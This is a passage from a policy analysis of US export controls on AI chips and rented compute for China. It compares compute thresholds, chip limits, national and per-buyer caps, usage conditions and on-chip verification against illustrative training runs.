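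BIS may have set the threshold simply to spare small customers. It would have struggled to review every Chinese start-up that wanted to rent a few servers. In January 2025 it was willing to let any buyer in a middle-group country receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, and it described those orders as small. The new limit is less than half that amount.

If BIS intended to leave room for second-tier models, it left very little. V3 was second-tier in December 2024, but by late 2026 better models were free to download. Kimi K3 was second-tier in July 2026, and a training run of its size would take between one and nearly three years at the 16-bit rate. Because the threshold is fixed, the models a company could train below it will fall further behind unless training methods improve fast enough to compensate.

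Larger second-tier runs could still go ahead with licences. A company would need about 3,100 H100s, or some 49 million TPP, to train K3 in 90 days if the smaller estimate of its training compute is right. BIS could approve a cluster of that size and refuse one of 100,000 chips. Its decisions on such applications would be much better evidence of what it will tolerate than the threshold is.

### Responses from industry and China

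Suppliers treated the rule as close to a ban. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to the Korean outlet Chosun Biz, as cited by Nanos and colleagues. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order, and banks suspended loans for related projects. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled cloud business by early December.

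These reactions went further than the rule required. BIS could still approve exports to the five countries, and chips already in transit when the rule took effect could arrive until 21 December under certain conditions. But suppliers could not know how BIS would decide, and banks had little reason to finance a data centre whose main tenant might have to leave in February.

Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips. Thousands of Nvidia B300 Blackwell chips reportedly came up for resale, and a seller called GPU Mart attributed a surge in its sales to the rule (Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). A vendor in Shenzhen told a newspaper that he also sold to Russians and Iranians.

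This is a serious risk for the policy. An American supplier or a friendly government can make a data centre in Malaysia cut off a Chinese customer, but the United States loses that control if the operator sells the chips and a smuggler takes them to Shenzhen. The Chinese buyer can then use them without limit. Downing reported that the black-market price of B300 servers had already risen to $2.8 million per rack before the rule came out, so smugglers had a strong incentive.

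Smuggling may already be larger than officials have acknowledged. Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Part of their evidence is that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Smuggling doesn't explain all of the difference, because China counts goods by where they were made, even if they arrive through another country, and the category includes ordinary servers. But servers passing through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which the analysts consider too high for ordinary machines. The trade figures support the claim that restricted servers reached China but can't confirm the total.

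China's commerce ministry accused the United States on 17 November of abusing export controls and interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and other countries. It said the rule departed from an understanding between the two countries' leaders, and it threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion": Chinese foreign ministry* (2026).

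The ministry's complaint about trade with other countries is stronger against this rule than it would be against a limit on direct exports, because a Malaysian company now needs Washington's permission to rent computers to a Chinese one, even if no American takes part in the deal. BIS calls the rule a "logical extension" of its existing controls, and it did make them more consistent, since limits on buying chips do little if a company can rent the same ones. But the administration had also approved H200 sales to China itself, where chips are much harder to switch off than in Malaysia.

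BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS will add up capacity across linked centres. Existing data centres must have their licences by four weeks after comments close, so many will have to apply before they know whether BIS will change the threshold or the method.

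## How the next rule could define the line

Congress may set the next limit before BIS finishes reading the comments on its own. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which contains three measures on chips and chipmaking equipment. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports McGuire's reading that the bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access. Congress could still drop the measures. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that it dropped a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the previous year's bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

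As introduced earlier in 2026, these chip bills limit chips, not models. A rule meant to permit second-tier training and restrict frontier training could also limit the training run, the buyer's total computing power, the model's test scores, the developer's size or how the buyer uses the chips. Whichever it limits, officials need a number they can check, and most of the evidence is inside China.

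### A fixed amount of training compute

The simplest line is a total number of operations. BIS chose 10^26 for its short-lived control on model weights, and California and New York use the same number in their laws on frontier AI. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that the Act presumes a general-purpose model above this threshold poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

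The choice between these two numbers matters a lot for second-tier models. Kimi K3 probably took between 9 × 10^24 and 2.5 × 10^25 operations to pretrain, a range that spans the European threshold but is far below the American one. Ansari cites a recommendation that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26.

These laws are only a partial precedent, because a developer that crosses the threshold takes on extra duties but may still train and sell the model. If a harmless model crosses it, the developer does some unnecessary paperwork, and government testers can examine the model itself afterwards. An export rule would use the threshold to decide who gets chips, and BIS cannot recall the chips if that decision was wrong.

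Enforcement would also be harder. Both the EU law and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, relied on companies to report their own training compute, and Ansari found no independent technical way to check those reports. A Californian company that lies to its regulator risks a fine, but BIS has little power over a laboratory in Hangzhou, which would have a strong incentive to report a low figure. The EU might learn more, since its law also covers Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe.

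### A share of the largest run

A fixed threshold shrinks relative to the frontier every year. To avoid this, a rule could set the line at a share of the compute used in the largest known training run. BIS did something similar in January 2025, when it sized some allowances to keep buyers in friendly and neutral countries about 12 months behind the frontier.

Suppose the largest training run takes 5 × 10^26 operations, slightly more than Grok 3 took, and frontier runs grow by a factor of 4.2 each year. This table compares a line at one tenth of the largest run with a fixed line at 10^26 operations.

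| Time from the start | Largest run (FLOP) | One-tenth line (FLOP) | Fixed line as a share of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 20% |
| 1 year | 2.1 × 10^27 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 5% |
| 2 years | 8.8 × 10^27 | 8.8 × 10^26 | 1% |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10^28 | 3.7 × 10^27 | 0.3% |

The one-tenth line is stricter at first, but it rises above the fixed line after about six months. It always leaves a developer at the limit about 19 months behind the frontier in training compute, while under the fixed line the lag starts at 13 months and grows by a year every year.

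Neither line keeps Chinese models at a constant level of ability. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, a developer at the fixed line could match the original frontier model in about 18 months, and one at the one-tenth line could do so in about 11.

A government that mainly wants to stay ahead could accept that. One that fears a particular ability, such as finding serious flaws in widely used software, would need a line that falls as methods improve. On the same assumption, a line that starts at 10^26 operations would have to drop to about 1.2 × 10^24 within four years to block the same ability. Some 400 H100s could perform that many operations in 90 days. No export control could keep clusters that small out of China, so a falling line can only delay China in gaining the ability.

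To set a relative line, BIS would also need to know the size of the largest training run, which the leading developers no longer publish. They could report it to BIS in confidence, but if BIS then published a line at one tenth of that size, anyone could calculate the original figure. And a single enormous run by an American company would raise the limit for every Chinese company.

### What training compute leaves out

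The oldest objection to compute thresholds is that methods keep improving. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) argue that better designs and training techniques would soon make any fixed threshold outdated. They propose that an expert panel revise the number regularly, and note that the European Commission can already change the EU's threshold without a full vote in parliament.

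The panel would still need a way to choose the new threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest running a broad set of capability tests and adjusting the threshold when a model reaches a given score with less compute than before. For example, if a certain score took 10^26 operations when officials set the threshold and a developer later reaches it with 2.5 × 10^25, officials could cut the threshold to a quarter of its original value. The AI Diffusion Rule did not allow this kind of reduction.

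Reinforcement learning is a problem for any threshold that counts only pretraining, as K3.1 Pro showed. A legal definition can cover it by counting every stage of training, as BIS's did in January 2025 and California's does now. The total is harder for an outsider to measure, because a developer can spread reinforcement learning over many sites and continue it for months after releasing a model, which leaves no obvious moment to add it up.

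Developers can also move computing power from training a model to running it. British and American testers gave each model a budget of 100 million tokens for an attempt at a simulated network attack. By the standard estimate, a model with 40 billion active parameters needs 8 × 10^18 operations to write that many tokens, about one four-hundred-thousandth of what DeepSeek needed to pretrain V3. Unlike limits on training, limits on total computing power restrict how many such attacks someone can run at once, but they cannot prevent a single long attempt.

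Distillation is harder still, because most of the relevant computing took place in someone else's data centre. BIS tried to account for this in 2025 by adding the teacher model's compute to the student model's in some cases. That works for an honest developer with good records, but a company that has secretly collected millions of answers from an American model will not declare them, and the compute it used for its own training may be tiny. American developers can do more than BIS to prevent this, by watching for customers who collect answers on a large scale.

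Ansari lists two further loopholes, which Pistillo and Villalobos identified. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, or train a small model below the threshold and then enlarge it. A rule could close both loopholes by counting all the operations used to train a model and any earlier models it was built from. But for a model built on open weights, that might mean counting training that another company did and never disclosed.

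Despite these criticisms, Belfield's point that officials can apply a compute threshold before a training run begins still holds. But the criticisms show that a threshold is much better at identifying models that deserve a closer look than at ruling out danger below the line. A domestic regulator can examine those models further, but an export agency mostly cannot, so this weakness matters more for export controls.

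### Limits on each chip

Chip limits are much easier to apply. Engineers can measure a chip's speed in the United States before it ships, so the only thing anyone has to verify in China is where the chip ends up.

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), in the version that Senator Jim Banks introduced in April, would put these limits into statute. It has two classes:

- **Covered chips** would need a licence for China. They include data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, some slower but denser ones, and any with a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, which brings in the H20.
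- **Restricted chips** are those with a TPP of 21,000 or more and some very dense ones. The class also includes any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more that first went on sale after 1 January 2026.

The *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Brian Mast proposed in June, would have required BIS to refuse every licence for a restricted chip going to China. It would also have cancelled all existing licences for covered chips, including those for H200s.

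The launch date makes this limit stricter over time. BIS could license an H200, but it would have to refuse a new chip of the same speed. As Nvidia and AMD stop making their older products, Chinese companies would have fewer chips they could legally buy. Under the sliding scale, by contrast, they could expect a better chip with each new American generation.

Statutory numbers are also hard to change. BIS could not revise them until two years after the administration sent Congress a national AI strategy, and even then it would have to consult two committees and win a majority vote among the agencies that oversee export policy. This would keep a president from trading the limits away in a negotiation over magnets. It would also delay a fix if Nvidia designed another chip to get around them, as it did with the H800.

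A chip limit still does not distinguish a second-tier training run from a frontier one. About 32,000 H200s could together pass 10^26 operations in 90 days, but each chip would be below the limit for restricted chips.

### The rolling technical threshold

In a letter on 18 July 2025, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, called for the limit to be a "floating technical benchmark" set slightly above what Chinese chipmakers could do, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025). In his August letter to Lutnick, he renamed it the rolling technical threshold and added the cap on China's total computing power at 10 percent of America's.

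Under the proposal, American intelligence agencies would assess each year which chips China can make and how many. BIS would then set limits on TPP, performance density, link speed and memory bandwidth. American companies could sell chips that are at most marginally better than the best China produces at a "commercially relevant scale".

This approach is attractive because China would gain little from an American chip that is hardly better than its own. But the House Select Committee on the CCP did not define "marginal" or "commercially relevant", and the threshold could be surprisingly high. In its letter, the committee calls Huawei's Ascend 910C China's leading chip in both quality and quantity. The 910C's rated TPP is about 12,000, three-quarters of the H100's. The committee also cites a projection that Huawei could make up to 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025. Moolenaar thought the H20 was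 too good to sell to China, but if 200,000 chips is a commercially relevant scale, Nvidia could have sold China a chip with five times the H20's TPP.

Officials could set a lower limit by using measured performance, which would be roughly 9,500 TPP for the 910C if DeepSeek's researchers are right. But officials would need good information, and Beijing could exaggerate Huawei's progress to get better American chips. An amendment offered in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June would require an assessment of Chinese AI chips, including their manufacturing costs and yields (the share of chips that work). BIS would need that kind of detail every year.

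### A cap on the national total

Moolenaar added the cap because a threshold for individual chips would still allow what he called "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips". In December 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) argued again that total computing power matters more than the efficiency of each chip. The AI OVERWATCH Act contains a weaker version of the cap, with no numerical limit. Before approving a licence, BIS would have to certify that the licence would not harm the American lead in "total nationally installed processing power capacity".

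China may already have been below the 10 percent cap at the end of 2025, when it had about one million H100-equivalents of AI computing power. The five largest American cloud companies have 71 percent of the world total. If they stand in for the United States, the cap is 7 percent of the world total, or about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and China could have bought another 400,000.

The letter defines China's total as the chips it makes plus the chips sold into it, which leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Counting even the lowest estimate of those rented chips would have put China over the cap immediately.

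BIS could add up legal sales from licences without needing anyone in China to confirm the figures. Huawei's output and the number of smuggled chips are uncertain. SemiAnalysis estimates that smuggled chips total 1.5 gigawatts, equivalent to about a million H100s. An error of that size would be more than twice the spare allowance.

The cap would not stop a single large run either. A cluster of 1.4 million H100-equivalents could perform about 4 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, which is near the projected frontier for late 2026. Beijing is unlikely to be able or willing to pool every chip in the country, but the cap would permit it.

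### A cap on each buyer

A limit on each buyer's chips comes closer to limiting the model, because officials can start from a permitted amount of training and work out how many chips it takes. At 40 percent utilisation, a company needs about 3,200 H100-equivalents to train with 10^25 operations in 90 days, and about 16,000 to train with 5 × 10^25. A licensing officer can use these figures because the application shows the quantity of chips but nothing about the model. A company could still train with four times as many operations by running the same chips for a year.

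The United States has used this kind of threshold before. The 2023 executive order imposed reporting duties on cloud providers whose clusters had fast links and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s, more than a hundred times the capacity that now requires a licence under the November rule on rented chips.

BIS could count the chips it licenses, but not the ones a buyer gets from Huawei, a smuggler or another Chinese company. Electricity use offers a rough check, and infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre. But Ansari warns that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other work, such as a climate simulation. Companies could also divide a training run between several buyers. Developers have pretrained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. These models are far smaller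 than K3, but a cap on buyers will become less effective if the method works at larger sizes.

### Test scores and company size

Test scores are the most direct measure of what a model can do, and the United States can verify some of them without China's help. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4, and it could test a closed model through an app or a programming interface.

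The result comes too late to stop the training run that produced the model, but BIS could use it for the next licence. For instance, it might refuse more chips to any company whose latest model was less than six months behind the frontier. A company that wanted chips would then have a reason to keep its best model secret or make it do badly on tests. The company might also remove dangerous abilities before release, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro. Officials worried about cyberattacks should welcome that, but those worried about the American lead would see it as evasion.

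Al Ramiah and colleagues oppose using tests as the main trigger because testers look for dangers they already know about. Rankings can also change faster than BIS decides on many applications, as K3.1 Pro's did.

A rule could set the line by the developer's size instead of the model's characteristics. California reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Applied to chips for China, a similar threshold would restrict Alibaba even if it wanted to train a small model. It would miss a military laboratory, which has no revenue, and a low-revenue start-up whose investors could fund a very large model. Revenue would also be harder to check for private companies such as DeepSeek, which do not have to publish audited accounts as listed companies do.

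Spending on the training run is closer to what matters, but a spending limit becomes looser as chips get cheaper. At $2 an hour for an H100, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. If the price fell to $1, the same money would buy 2 × 10^26 operations. A Chinese company can also report a low figure by leaving out experiments or using subsidised electricity.

### Conditions on what buyers do

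A licence can also allow the chips but forbid certain uses. The January 2026 rule does this for military users but does not limit model size. Moolenaar's letter went further for rented chips, proposing that cloud providers identify their customers, log every computing job, and turn away military users and any Chinese customer attempting a frontier training run. Chinese companies could still rent chips for smaller models.

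This is probably the closest anyone has come to proposing an enforceable second-tier allowance, because cloud providers already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. At 40 percent utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 70 million H100 hours, so a provider could warn BIS when a customer had used half of that, without reading the customer's code or data.

In one set of experiments that Ansari describes, software recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested how well this works on customers who try to disguise their jobs. A customer could also split its work between providers, so each would see only part of the total.

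Inside China, these conditions depend mainly on the buyer's promises, because American officials cannot inspect a data centre there without Beijing's agreement. The AI OVERWATCH Act would raise the standard beyond what most buyers could meet. BIS would have to certify, with "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms", that the buyer has never supported China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities and never will. Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies, would be unlikely to qualify.

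### Checks built into the chip

Another June amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require that exported AI chips have a security mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them.

The most practical form is a location check. A trusted server sends the chip a coded request and times the response. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick response proves that the chip is nearby. A chip in Singapore could respond to a server in the same city within a few milliseconds. If it were in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the response would take at least 17 milliseconds. Ansari considers this feasible in the near term and cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

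Location checks would help against smuggling, but they would not show what a legally exported H200 in Shanghai is being used for. Enforcing a limit on training compute would require the chip to count its operations and either report them or stop when it reached its allowance. One proposal would slow a chip to 1 percent of its speed when its licence expired.

The H100 already has operation counters, but Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults, so a determined owner could probably tamper with them. Secure counters need new hardware. Ansari cites an estimate that these would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. If work had begun in 2026, the system would be ready between about 2031 and 2034. The designers would also have to combine the counts from thousands of chips into one total for each model, but the secure computing functions on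 current AI chips cannot yet cover a job that runs across many chips.

Belfield describes a less ambitious method, in which auditors send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditors learn whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

China would have to accept chips that report to someone else, and Chinese officials had already raised security concerns about Nvidia's chips by August 2025. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests how rivals could trust the same device. Each side could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock if the two gave different results. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, testing one device in a thousand would give inspectors a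 63 percent chance of finding at least one of them. Chips without the mechanism would have to go on a register, and China already has at least a million H100-equivalents of those.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, has described what complete verification might involve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Inspectors would at first have constant physical access to the chips, and nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations.

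Their ban would cover a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's. It would also bind American companies, so it would not create a second tier for China. But enforcing any rule that depends on knowing how much compute a Chinese company actually used in training would require much of the same access, and Beijing is unlikely to grant that access for a limit that applies only to China.

### Four cases under each method

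The following table is also an illustration. It applies an invented version of each rule to four invented projects:

- a run of 3 × 10^24 operations, about the size of DeepSeek-V3's;
- a run of 1.1 × 10^26, just above the American threshold;
- a small model trained with 2 × 10^23 operations on a frontier model's answers;
- a modest base model that took 10^25 operations, followed by 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning.

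The times assume 40 percent utilisation, which is generous for reinforcement learning.

| Rule | Run of 3 × 10^24 | Run of 1.1 × 10^26 | Small distilled model | Heavy reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 10^26, all stages counted | Permitted | Restricted | Permitted | Permitted |
| One tenth of the largest run, starting at 5 × 10^25 | Permitted | Restricted for about 7 months | Permitted | Restricted for about 2 months, or never if only pretraining counts |
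| Chip limit of 21,000 TPP | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| National cap of 10% | Permitted while China is below it | Permitted while China is below it | Permitted while China is below it | Permitted while China is below it |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents per buyer | Possible in 9 days | Possible in 11 months | Possible in 14 hours | Possible in 6 months |
| No new chips if the last model was under six months behind | Depends on its scores | Next licence probably refused | Depends on its scores | Next licence probably refused |
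| Developer's revenue above $500 million | Depends on the company | Depends on the company | Depends on the company | Depends on the company |
| Licence that bars military use and runs above 10^26 | Permitted if civilian | Restricted | Permitted if civilian | Permitted if civilian |

Only the rules based on training compute separate the first two projects cleanly, and they work only if the developer reports its total honestly or a cloud provider can measure it. The cap on each buyer separates them by how long they take to train. A company could train another V3 in just over a week, but the larger run would need nearly a year of its computing, and frontier models would have improved by then.

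For chips going into China, I think a cap on each buyer is the most practical of these designs. BIS could derive the cap from a target for training compute, count chips against it as it licensed them, and revise it every year based on CAISI's tests of Chinese models. For rented chips, BIS could limit the compute used in each training run, because a cloud provider outside China can measure it. Neither limit would do much about the small distilled model, which takes less than a day to train on the capped cluster.
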